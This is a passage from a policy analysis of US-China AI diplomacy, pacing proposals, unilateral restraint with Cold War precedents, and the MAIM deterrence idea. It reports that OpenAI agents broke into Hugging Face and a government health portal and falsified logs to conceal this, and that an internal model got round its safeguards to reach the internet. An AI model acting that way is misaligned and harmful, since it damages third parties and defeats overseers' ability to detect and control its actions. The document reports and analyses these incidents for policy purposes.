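The visit produced the two September commitments in the table. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the official Chinese announcement, describes a dialogue "to exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises a White House fact sheet that contains the same two items and calls the first the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The two governments therefore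 agreed to meet, exchange views and set up the channel, but did not promise to reach any conclusion, report any particular kind of incident or change what their companies build.

The two governments have even given different accounts of what they agreed to call the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed on "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Official Chinese texts still use "artificial intelligence". The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason to be cautious about any agreement that only one side has described.

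### Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use their next meeting to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that Bessent did not say whether it was working yet.

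Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account mentions no limit on AI development and no agreement about military AI.

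Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the US opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good" but added, "we have to watch it".

The reported military understanding became public the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The understanding would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear promise, but no written statement from the talks includes it. Centrum.cz raises the question of whether a commander would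 have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The missing definitions matter because armed forces want AI partly for its speed, and an officer who approved every AI recommendation within seconds would arguably still be "involved". Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military hopes to use AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its opponents. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends.

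Also on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us", because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Nine weeks earlier, he had said that the US needed no guardrail except a good president. His speech the day before is easier to reconcile with the announcement, since he may object to international bodies but not to a deal between two leaders. China says it would prefer the UN to have a central role, but its foreign ministry has also called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The choice of forum therefore need not prevent an agreement.

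It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. UDN reported after the summit that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November, under the same trade mechanism as before. By 5 December neither government appeared to have published an account of a meeting on that date, and no result was known.

### How an incident channel would work

The channel is meant to stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face, an American company, and an Australian government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure in the same way, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion was not deliberate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*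 quotes him calling a hotline "a step in the right direction".

If an American company's AI agents got into a Chinese hospital's computers during testing, Washington would have to learn of the intrusion before it could warn Beijing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The US would have to replace the federal reporting rule that Trump cancelled. Companies would also have to detect the incidents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, and a company that trusted its own records might learn of an intrusion only after the victim did.

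Washington then has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the agents only read the hospital's files and left, the incident would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. A low threshold gives earlier warning but produces many more reports, and each one embarrasses the government that sends it. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count too.

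The channel also needs people to answer alerts. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, who could work in existing AI safety institutes or new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks word of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two presidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

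Protecting secrets may be the hardest part. Triolo thinks the channel could be useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. To convince Beijing that the hospital break-in was an accident, Washington might have to explain which model was involved, what it was trying to do and how it got in. Chinese officials would then learn something about the abilities of an unreleased American model, and perhaps about a software flaw that American intelligence agencies were using. A vaguer message would be safer but less convincing, especially since a government that had launched a real attack could also call it an accident.

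### A first step, or about as far as they can go?

The incident channel would not slow AI development, but some of the work of running it would also help with an agreement that did. Governments would learn more about what their own companies' systems do, and officials in both countries would get used to sharing uncomfortable facts. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University called a conversation about how each country sees the risks "the low-hanging fruit".

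Of the possible next steps, Reddy considers communication about incidents the most feasible, followed by common methods for testing models. Those methods could help the two countries agree on when a model's hacking abilities become dangerous, how to test the sealed environments meant to contain it, and which incidents to report. Any later limit on dangerous models would need the same definitions, though agreeing on them would not itself be regulation. He doubts that cooperation will extend to limiting capabilities, because each country believes it must not lose the race.

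China has an incentive to support rules on misuse, cyberattacks and communication in a crisis. A specialist in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a Stanford forum on the May summit, says Beijing worries about American companies developing powerful hacking tools that Chinese organisations cannot use to find their own weaknesses. But Beijing also hopes that AI agents will let it leap ahead, so the specialist expects it to pursue safeguards and faster development together.

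Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, is less hopeful. He thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The US is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any cooperation on AI difficult. He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Triolo said before the September summit that the two countries had yet to agree on basic matters such as the role of government, which models to test and how to test them.

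The Cold War is only weak evidence that a hotline leads to arms limits. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up theirs in June 1963 and signed the partial nuclear test ban less than two months later. But they had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and both agreements came after the Cuban missile crisis frightened the two governments. The hotline was probably more a result of that fear than a cause of the treaty. A serious AI accident might push Washington and Beijing toward agreement in the same way, and a working channel would then be useful mainly because it already existed.

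McGuire's assessment fits the results so far. In the two months after the Washington summit, the governments added one unwritten understanding and a promise of unspecified guardrails. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US announced tighter controls on China's access to advanced chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and the trade truce expires in January, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Because the same officials handle trade and AI, a breakdown over chips could easily stop the AI dialogue too.

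Washington's willingness to negotiate may also depend on the US lead over China in AI. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that the US is ahead gives him more freedom to approve talks on AI. Bessent made a similar point in May. If they are right, a US slowdown that erased the lead before negotiations began could make Washington less willing to negotiate.

### Unwilling or unable?

The diplomacy so far is good evidence that neither government wants to limit AI development now. It is much weaker evidence for premise 4, that no enforceable agreement is possible, because neither government is known to have proposed a limit to the other. Beijing's hostility to Amodei's plan does not show how it would respond if an American president offered equal limits and inspections in both countries.

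The agreements between the two governments do not settle the question either. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which helps explain why it was possible. Neither side had to give up revenue, chips or a chance of winning. Both would have to give up all three to limit development, so their success on easier subjects is only slight evidence that they could agree on such a limit.

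A government's willingness to make an agreement can change faster than the facts that would make one impossible, such as an inability to detect cheating. Trump went from rejecting guardrails to announcing joint ones in under ten weeks, although he could reverse himself just as quickly. Someone who cites premise 4 as a reason never to slow has to believe that neither a serious accident nor a change of president would make either government more willing. If Beijing refused a specific, reciprocal American offer, that would be much better evidence for this belief than anything that has happened so far.

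Trump and Xi plan to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Florida. A joint text that defined an AI incident and named the offices responsible for reporting one would go further than anything they have published, but it would not limit how fast either country develops AI.

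## How far could the US slow down without China?

Neither government is known to have offered the other a limit, so for now any slowdown would have to begin in the US alone. The US could stop regardless of what China did, slow down only as far as its lead allowed, or slow down for a trial period and extend the slowdown only if China slowed down too. Amodei has proposed a fourth policy, in which companies in the US and allied democracies agree on limits among themselves.

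| Policy | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional pause | Political support that survives China drawing level | China carries on alone, or a later US government restarts the race with no lead |
| Slowdown no longer than the lead allows | A good estimate of the lead and a rule for when to speed up again | The lead turns out to be shorter than it looked |
| Conditional offer | A way to tell whether China has matched it, and readiness to resume | China only pretends to match it, or Washington never carries out its threat to resume |
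| Coordination among companies in democracies | A new law or relief from antitrust rules | Some companies refuse to join, or the members use it to keep out competitors |

### Pausing, spending the lead or making an offer

The campaign group PauseAI US supports an unconditional pause, in which the US would stop building more powerful AI whether or not China did the same. This is the simplest policy to explain and to enforce at home, because nobody has to estimate the American lead or decide which models are too dangerous. It would also give Beijing the clearest possible evidence that Americans take the danger seriously.

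China would probably catch up 7 to 18 months after a complete halt. To support a longer pause, someone would have to believe either that stopping American projects removes much of the danger even while Chinese ones continue, or that China would stop for its own reasons. The US would also have less to offer in negotiations, because it would already have made the concession China might have asked for. It could threaten to restart, but the threat would weaken as China caught up and American researchers found other work. Even some people who want a complete stop want it to apply to other countries too. David Krueger told The Indian Express that the world needs an "immediate, indefinite, international moratorium".

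A slowdown limited by the lead avoids most of these problems by ending before China draws level. Suppose the US is *L* months ahead and wants to keep a reserve of *R* months. It can then afford to delay its own progress by

(*L* − *R*) / (1 − *t*) months,

where *t* is again the share of the delay that passes through to China. With a lead of eight months and a reserve of three, the US could afford a delay of five months if nothing passed through, or ten if half did. If the lead was really only five months, the five-month delay would use up all of it. The policy therefore needs a generous reserve, better information about unreleased Chinese models, and a government willing to speed up again on schedule even if the safety work is unfinished.

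A conditional offer would risk less of the US lead. Suppose the US ran its frontier development at half speed for four months and announced that it would return to full speed unless China limited its own largest training runs by then. If China ignored the offer, the US would lose at most two months of its lead. China would have a reason to accept in a trust game but not in a prisoner's dilemma, so its response would give the US some evidence about which game the two countries are in.

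The result could still be hard to interpret. China might refuse because it suspected a trick, or accept in public and keep training at a hidden site. American companies would have a strong incentive to report that China was cheating, since that would let them return to full speed. And if Washington kept extending the deadline, the offer would gradually become unconditional.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so he thinks researchers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two to study them. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face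 could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The first step of Amodei's September plan would embed evaluators from an outside organisation, such as the non-profit METR, in every frontier company. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. His precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the plan by the law firm Holland & Knight, notes that a company can take this step without coordinating with its competitors. After Anthropic committed to it, Altman said OpenAI would too.

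Dave Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what the employees working beside them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which suggests that low pay may not be the main problem. An evaluator that depends on such a large contract may also hesitate to criticise its customer. Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

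Amodei calls the second step democratic coordination, in which frontier companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Holland & Knight describe how such an agreement might work. It could set checkpoints, so that a model able to break into computers at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could release it or train it further. It could also limit companies' computing power for training, the kinds of training they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

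American antitrust law makes an agreement between AI companies to slow down risky. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from agreeing on unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts treat a bare agreement to restrict output as illegal without weighing its benefits, so a safety justification would probably not make it legal. Holland & Knight contrast a joint promise to slow capability development with a joint promise to fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it would not necessarily slow anyone down. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let competing companies discuss joint limits.

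The request drew criticism from both left and right. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. The American Conservative argues that the plan would create a cartel and protect established companies from new ones. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with each other. It would also cover companies that do not want to cooperate, which is why Amodei considers regulation the most effective way to pace development.

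His November essay outlines what such a law should contain. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the most detailed account of its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as when they release it. They would also report serious incidents.
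2. Government agencies or licensed outside testers would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could extend the wait.
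5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until their safety had improved to match.

Amodei wants these to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power but proposes no figures, so nobody can yet say how much the fifth principle would slow development.

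The time lost to the fourth is easier to estimate. If a new model would speed up research by 20%, the work a company does with its old model during a 75-day wait would have taken 62.5 days with the new one, so the company loses 12.5 days. If the new model would triple the speed of research, the company loses 50 days. The rule would slow companies slightly while AI helps research modestly, and much more once AI does most of the research, which is when Amodei most wants to slow down.

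None of the five principles depends on what China does. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he would have Congress slow American companies before China agreed to anything. In practice, he supports a slowdown limited by the US lead over China, and export controls to extend that lead.

### Would pacing cost the US its lead?

Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If American companies all slowed down together, they could keep their positions relative to each other, but that alone would not protect their position relative to Chinese companies.

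A US slowdown shortens the country's lead over China unless China slows by the same amount. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. This table shows how many months of lead would remain after delays of different lengths. Negative numbers mean China would reach those levels first. The 24-month lead is the most Anthropic hoped for if the US cut off China's access to both chips and distillation.

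| Delay to US progress | 8-month lead, no pass-through | 8-month lead, half passes through | 24-month lead, no pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 6.6 | 7.3 | 22.6 |
| 6 months | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| 1 year | −4 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 years | −16 | −4 | 0 |

If the US has an eight-month lead, it can delay by an extra year and stay in front only if that delay also slows China by at least four months. An extra two years would use up even the 24-month lead. Amodei's claim is therefore plausible for a slowdown of a few months, but for one or two years it depends on how effective export controls and defences against copying are.

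He seems to recognise the disadvantage of slowing down when writing about his own company. In November Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as calling the delay "very substantial in a race" in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of the Chinese.

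Others think the US has more room to slow down. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, argues that pacing need not endanger Western dominance because China is too far behind. Mowshowitz thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei believes, especially in the ability to push the frontier far beyond today's level. A larger lead would do little to reassure someone who holds the futility version of the argument about China.

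Amodei's claim would be strongest if American progress has recently sped up more than Chinese progress. METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Chinese developers have not accelerated as much, the American lead in capability is growing, and a moderate slowdown could hold it steady. But METR's estimate covers only one company, and Chinese developers can also use AI to speed up their research.

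The evidence on commercial advantage is thinner. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Investors evidently did not panic, but the rise may partly reflect good news in the same essay. Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after this passage attracted attention.

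### Too much, or far too little

Mark Zuckerberg opposes an industry-wide slowdown because he thinks companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. He said Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that its rivals do the same, according to The Indian Express. Companies do have an incentive to avoid accidents that hurt their own customers. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and weaker still for a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for the damage.

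David Sacks has accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that favour it. In April, months before the essay, he said on the *All-In* podcast that the company was very good at releasing products and at "scaring people". Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks the proposals all benefit Anthropic and would let the industry shape its own regulation. Restricting the law to frontier companies partly addresses this concern, because small companies would not have to pay for the tests. But a new company would still face the full cost as it approached the frontier, when it was about to become a serious competitor.

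Sacks was right when he said in September that the companies were free to slow down on their own, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have done so. But Amodei thinks voluntary restraint is not enough, because one company that refuses could put everyone in danger. Sacks' reply also does not help a company that would like to slow by six months but can't risk it unless its competitors slow too.

Critics on the other side say the plan does not go nearly far enough. Krueger says that regulation is not enough and that companies need to stop building more powerful AI. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he believes superintelligence can be built safely, or how he would find out in time that it could not. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to a pause only because of China, or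 has other reasons that would lead him to oppose one even if Beijing agreed to it.

OpenAI has proposed a different kind of limit. In an essay published the same day as Amodei's sequel, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, with new safeguards required at each step. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Until someone answers those questions, the proposal gives companies no reason to expect restraint from each other.

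### What happened when companies slowed alone

Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping while competitors kept going would not help anyone. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

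Anthropic had applied the argument about China to its American competitors, and replaced an unconditional promise with one limited by its lead. By September, Karpf described it as winning the AI race, and in November it announced the six-week delay. The delay is smaller than it sounds because small-scale research continues. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, far short of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. He presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The company seems willing to accept short delays that it can end whenever it likes, but not to promise that it will stop while others continue.

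OpenAI paused some of its training because it was worried about its own systems. After the Hugging Face break-in and signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) refers to "great cost and delays" from the new security measures. Monitoring alone required extra computation equal to about 20% of the computation that the company was monitoring.

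The second pause was broader. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an internal model had got round its safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that the company accepted this without knowing what other developers were doing. OpenAI has not quantified this, but it had released GPT-6 Astra within weeks of the first pause and remained one of the leading companies after the second.

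So a company can slow down alone for a few weeks and stay competitive, even when competitors are only months apart. Nobody has tested whether a company could survive a six-month pause. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, quotes one market-leading company as saying it expects to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. Antitrust law makes it hard for competitors to agree to this.

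Slowing down alone would be easier for the US than for a single company in some ways and harder in others. The US has more time to spare than any one company because it leads China by more than most American companies lead each other. Customers and employees can leave a company within weeks, but they cannot easily leave the whole US AI industry for China's. Governments may also negotiate limits with each other without breaking antitrust law. But American companies are subject to the same courts, hire each other's staff and could face the same regulator if one of them cheated, whereas no court could enforce a promise between the US and China. The US also risks more by misjudging its lead, since it may lose its security where a company would lose money.

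Within days, OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, which is a small sign that restraint can spread. Amodei calls this effect a "race to the top", in which good practices help a company recruit and its competitors then copy them. However, embedding evaluators is a much smaller burden than a long delay, and Chinese companies compete with Anthropic for recruits far less than OpenAI does.

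### Can one side's restraint prompt the other's?

The idea that a country can start mutual restraint by going first is older than the debate about AI. Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, developed it during the Cold War in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He proposed that the US take small steps to reduce tension, announcing each one in advance and carrying it out on schedule. The US would invite the Soviet Union to reciprocate, but would not make that a condition of the first step. Each step had to be easy to check, and none could weaken the American ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If the Soviet Union reciprocated, the next step could be larger. If it took advantage, the US would resist firmly and then try again.

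The countries involved had already attempted something similar with nuclear tests. On 31 March 1958, just after finishing a large series of tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if others did. The US and Britain, which were about to begin their own series, regarded this as propaganda and went ahead. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September. From November, all three countries stopped testing for almost three years while they negotiated a treaty. The pause had no inspections and eventually no formal commitment behind it. On 1 September 1961, at the height of the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests that it must have been preparing for months. The US resumed underground tests two weeks later but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962.

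Because of this, President John F. Kennedy vowed in March 1962 "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also said that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never take place. A long AI pause would raise the same difficulty, because researchers with no models to train would leave, making it harder for the US to restart.

In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the US would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Other countries could check that the US kept this promise without sending inspectors. The Soviet press printed his speech, and Nikita Khrushchev welcomed it and said he was halting production of strategic bombers. The partial test ban followed in August.

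The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied this exchange in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) as a partial test of Osgood's theory. Both sides had chosen concessions that gave up little. The US had finished a large series of atmospheric nuclear tests the previous November and needed time to study the results, and missiles were making bombers less important to the Soviet Union. The missile crisis had given both leaders a strong reason to seek an agreement. Kennedy's announcement may have shown Khrushchev that the time was right, but it did not have to persuade him to want an agreement.

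President Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 looked at first like an even greater success. The US ended its offensive programme unilaterally and destroyed its stocks, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union joined a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, one of the programme's former leaders, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed that the American programme had continued in greater secrecy.

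Soviet cheating on the biological weapons ban did the US little strategic harm, because American security never depended on those weapons. Nixon could safely give them up because the US kept its nuclear weapons. The US would have no comparable protection if it gave up superintelligence and China secretly built it, unless nuclear weapons could still deter a country that had superintelligence.

Two later cases complicate the pattern. Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests from August 1985 until February 1987, but the US kept testing throughout. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced he would withdraw most short-range American nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. Bush feared that the collapsing Soviet state might lose control of its weapons, and Gorbachev had reason to share that fear.

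| First step | Could the other side see a violation? | Did the other side already want restraint? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Tests yes, preparations no | For a time | Nearly three years without tests, then a surprise Soviet series |
| Kennedy, 1963 | Yes | Yes, after the missile crisis | A treaty within two months |
| Nixon, 1969 | No | Apparently not | A treaty that the Soviet Union broke in secret |
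| Gorbachev, 1985 | Mostly | No | The US kept testing |
| Bush, 1991 | Only in part | Yes | Matching Soviet promises within eight days |

With so few cases, nobody can separate the causes cleanly. The other side's own interests seem to have mattered most, since Washington did not reciprocate a visible step in 1985, while Moscow reciprocated a barely verifiable one in 1991. Visibility mattered more for whether restraint lasted. Kennedy's and Nixon's steps both required little sacrifice and led to treaties, but a country could hide a biological laboratory far more easily than an explosion in the atmosphere. The 1961 case also shows that a country that wants to be able to respond has to keep its people and equipment ready, even while it holds back.

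In AI, training runs at the largest data centres are closer to atmospheric tests, and research on better algorithms is closer to work in a biological laboratory. An American first step would therefore have the best chance if it covered the largest training runs, lasted for a fixed period, and left data centres and research teams intact. It would also have to avoid the Soviet mistake of March 1958, when Moscow announced a halt to nuclear tests just after finishing a series of them. If American companies stopped just after finishing a new generation of models, Beijing could easily conclude that they were pausing only because they were already ahead. Chinese commentators said the same in September about a plan that had not stopped anything.

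## Could the US make China slow down?

A country can take the first step, as the US did in 1963, but its rival can ignore the example. The US could also pressure China. It could withhold the chips and models that Chinese developers use, which would slow them whether or not Beijing agreed. It could threaten to disable a Chinese project that becomes too dangerous. It could also offer to relax its restrictions on chips and models in return for limits on Chinese AI.

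The US already tries to hold back Chinese AI through export controls and efforts to stop distillation. These measures may add months to the American lead, but China does much of its own research and is building its own chips, so they can delay a Chinese superintelligence but probably can't prevent one. To get China to stop, the US would need to make a threat or an offer that Beijing took seriously.

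### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for a threat. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief executive who opposed the 2023 pause, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of it and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. Each power would threaten to sabotage any project that seemed to endanger its survival, so no power would dare to race ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

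MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. But MAIM is a threat to act first rather than to retaliate. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison leaves out that China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons.

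Mutual vulnerability is supposed to restrain both sides. Frontier AI depends on data centres that are too large and hot to hide easily, and most AI companies have weak security. If each country can disrupt the other's projects, neither gains much by racing ahead. The proposal includes an escalation ladder, a series of responses from covert interference to open attacks and wider hostilities, which gives the target several chances to back down. It also calls for talks about where the limits lie, for inspections, and for both countries to avoid fortifying their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a way to get through the next few years until verified agreements can replace it. They doubt that governments will build verification systems unless they are forced to.

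The threat applies mainly to whoever is ahead, which for now is the US. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, accordingly treats China as the country making the threats and breaks the argument into three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the US alone has superintelligence (70% likely).
- If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
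- The US will then back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these figures gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI development. They are one analyst's judgement, and lowering each by ten points would cut the result to 15%. In an earlier essay, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney questioned whether either country could gain a decisive advantage when their AI is only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated research could quickly turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one.

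In its usual form, MAIM gives the US a reason to slow down and does little to slow China. The US could use it to slow China only if China took the lead or the US had already stopped.

### Could the threat work?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing a line, and the threatening country must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The threatening country must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The rival must stand to lose more than it could gain, and must weigh costs against benefits.

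The first difficulty is reliably observing a rival's progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal assumes, because even developers cannot predict exactly what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government knows less than they do. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their plan at least includes ways to improve visibility. MIRI says the plan is circular, because a country needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but is supposed to use the threat to obtain the inspections. Spying could solve this problem if it worked well enough at the start.

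Roussel and colleagues conjecture that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when countries are unsure how far ahead or behind they are, so more information might not always slow a race. Inspectors who checked only whether large training runs had stopped would reveal less about who was ahead than inspectors who tested each side's best models.

Another question is what should trigger an attack. Hendrycks gives the example of an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human researchers. MIRI objects that this is the last possible moment to react, and that a country could approach it in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also think a threat can deter even if its threshold is vague. American generals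 have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid, though there may be other reasons for that.

Events in 2026 support MIRI's point about small steps. By June, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and no government appears to have treated that as close to justifying force. MIRI would draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of chips. That would make violations easier to see, but many would involve ordinary commercial computing, and a threat to use force over that is harder to believe.

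In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, an analyst at RAND, doubts that either country could carry out the threat, arguing that neither could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centres would be hard to protect by putting them underground, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. MIRI thinks sabotage would only delay a project. In the war games it describes, the US and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI and both kept going, more slowly. MIRI's account reports no game in which sabotage stopped development completely, but acknowledges that the sample was small.

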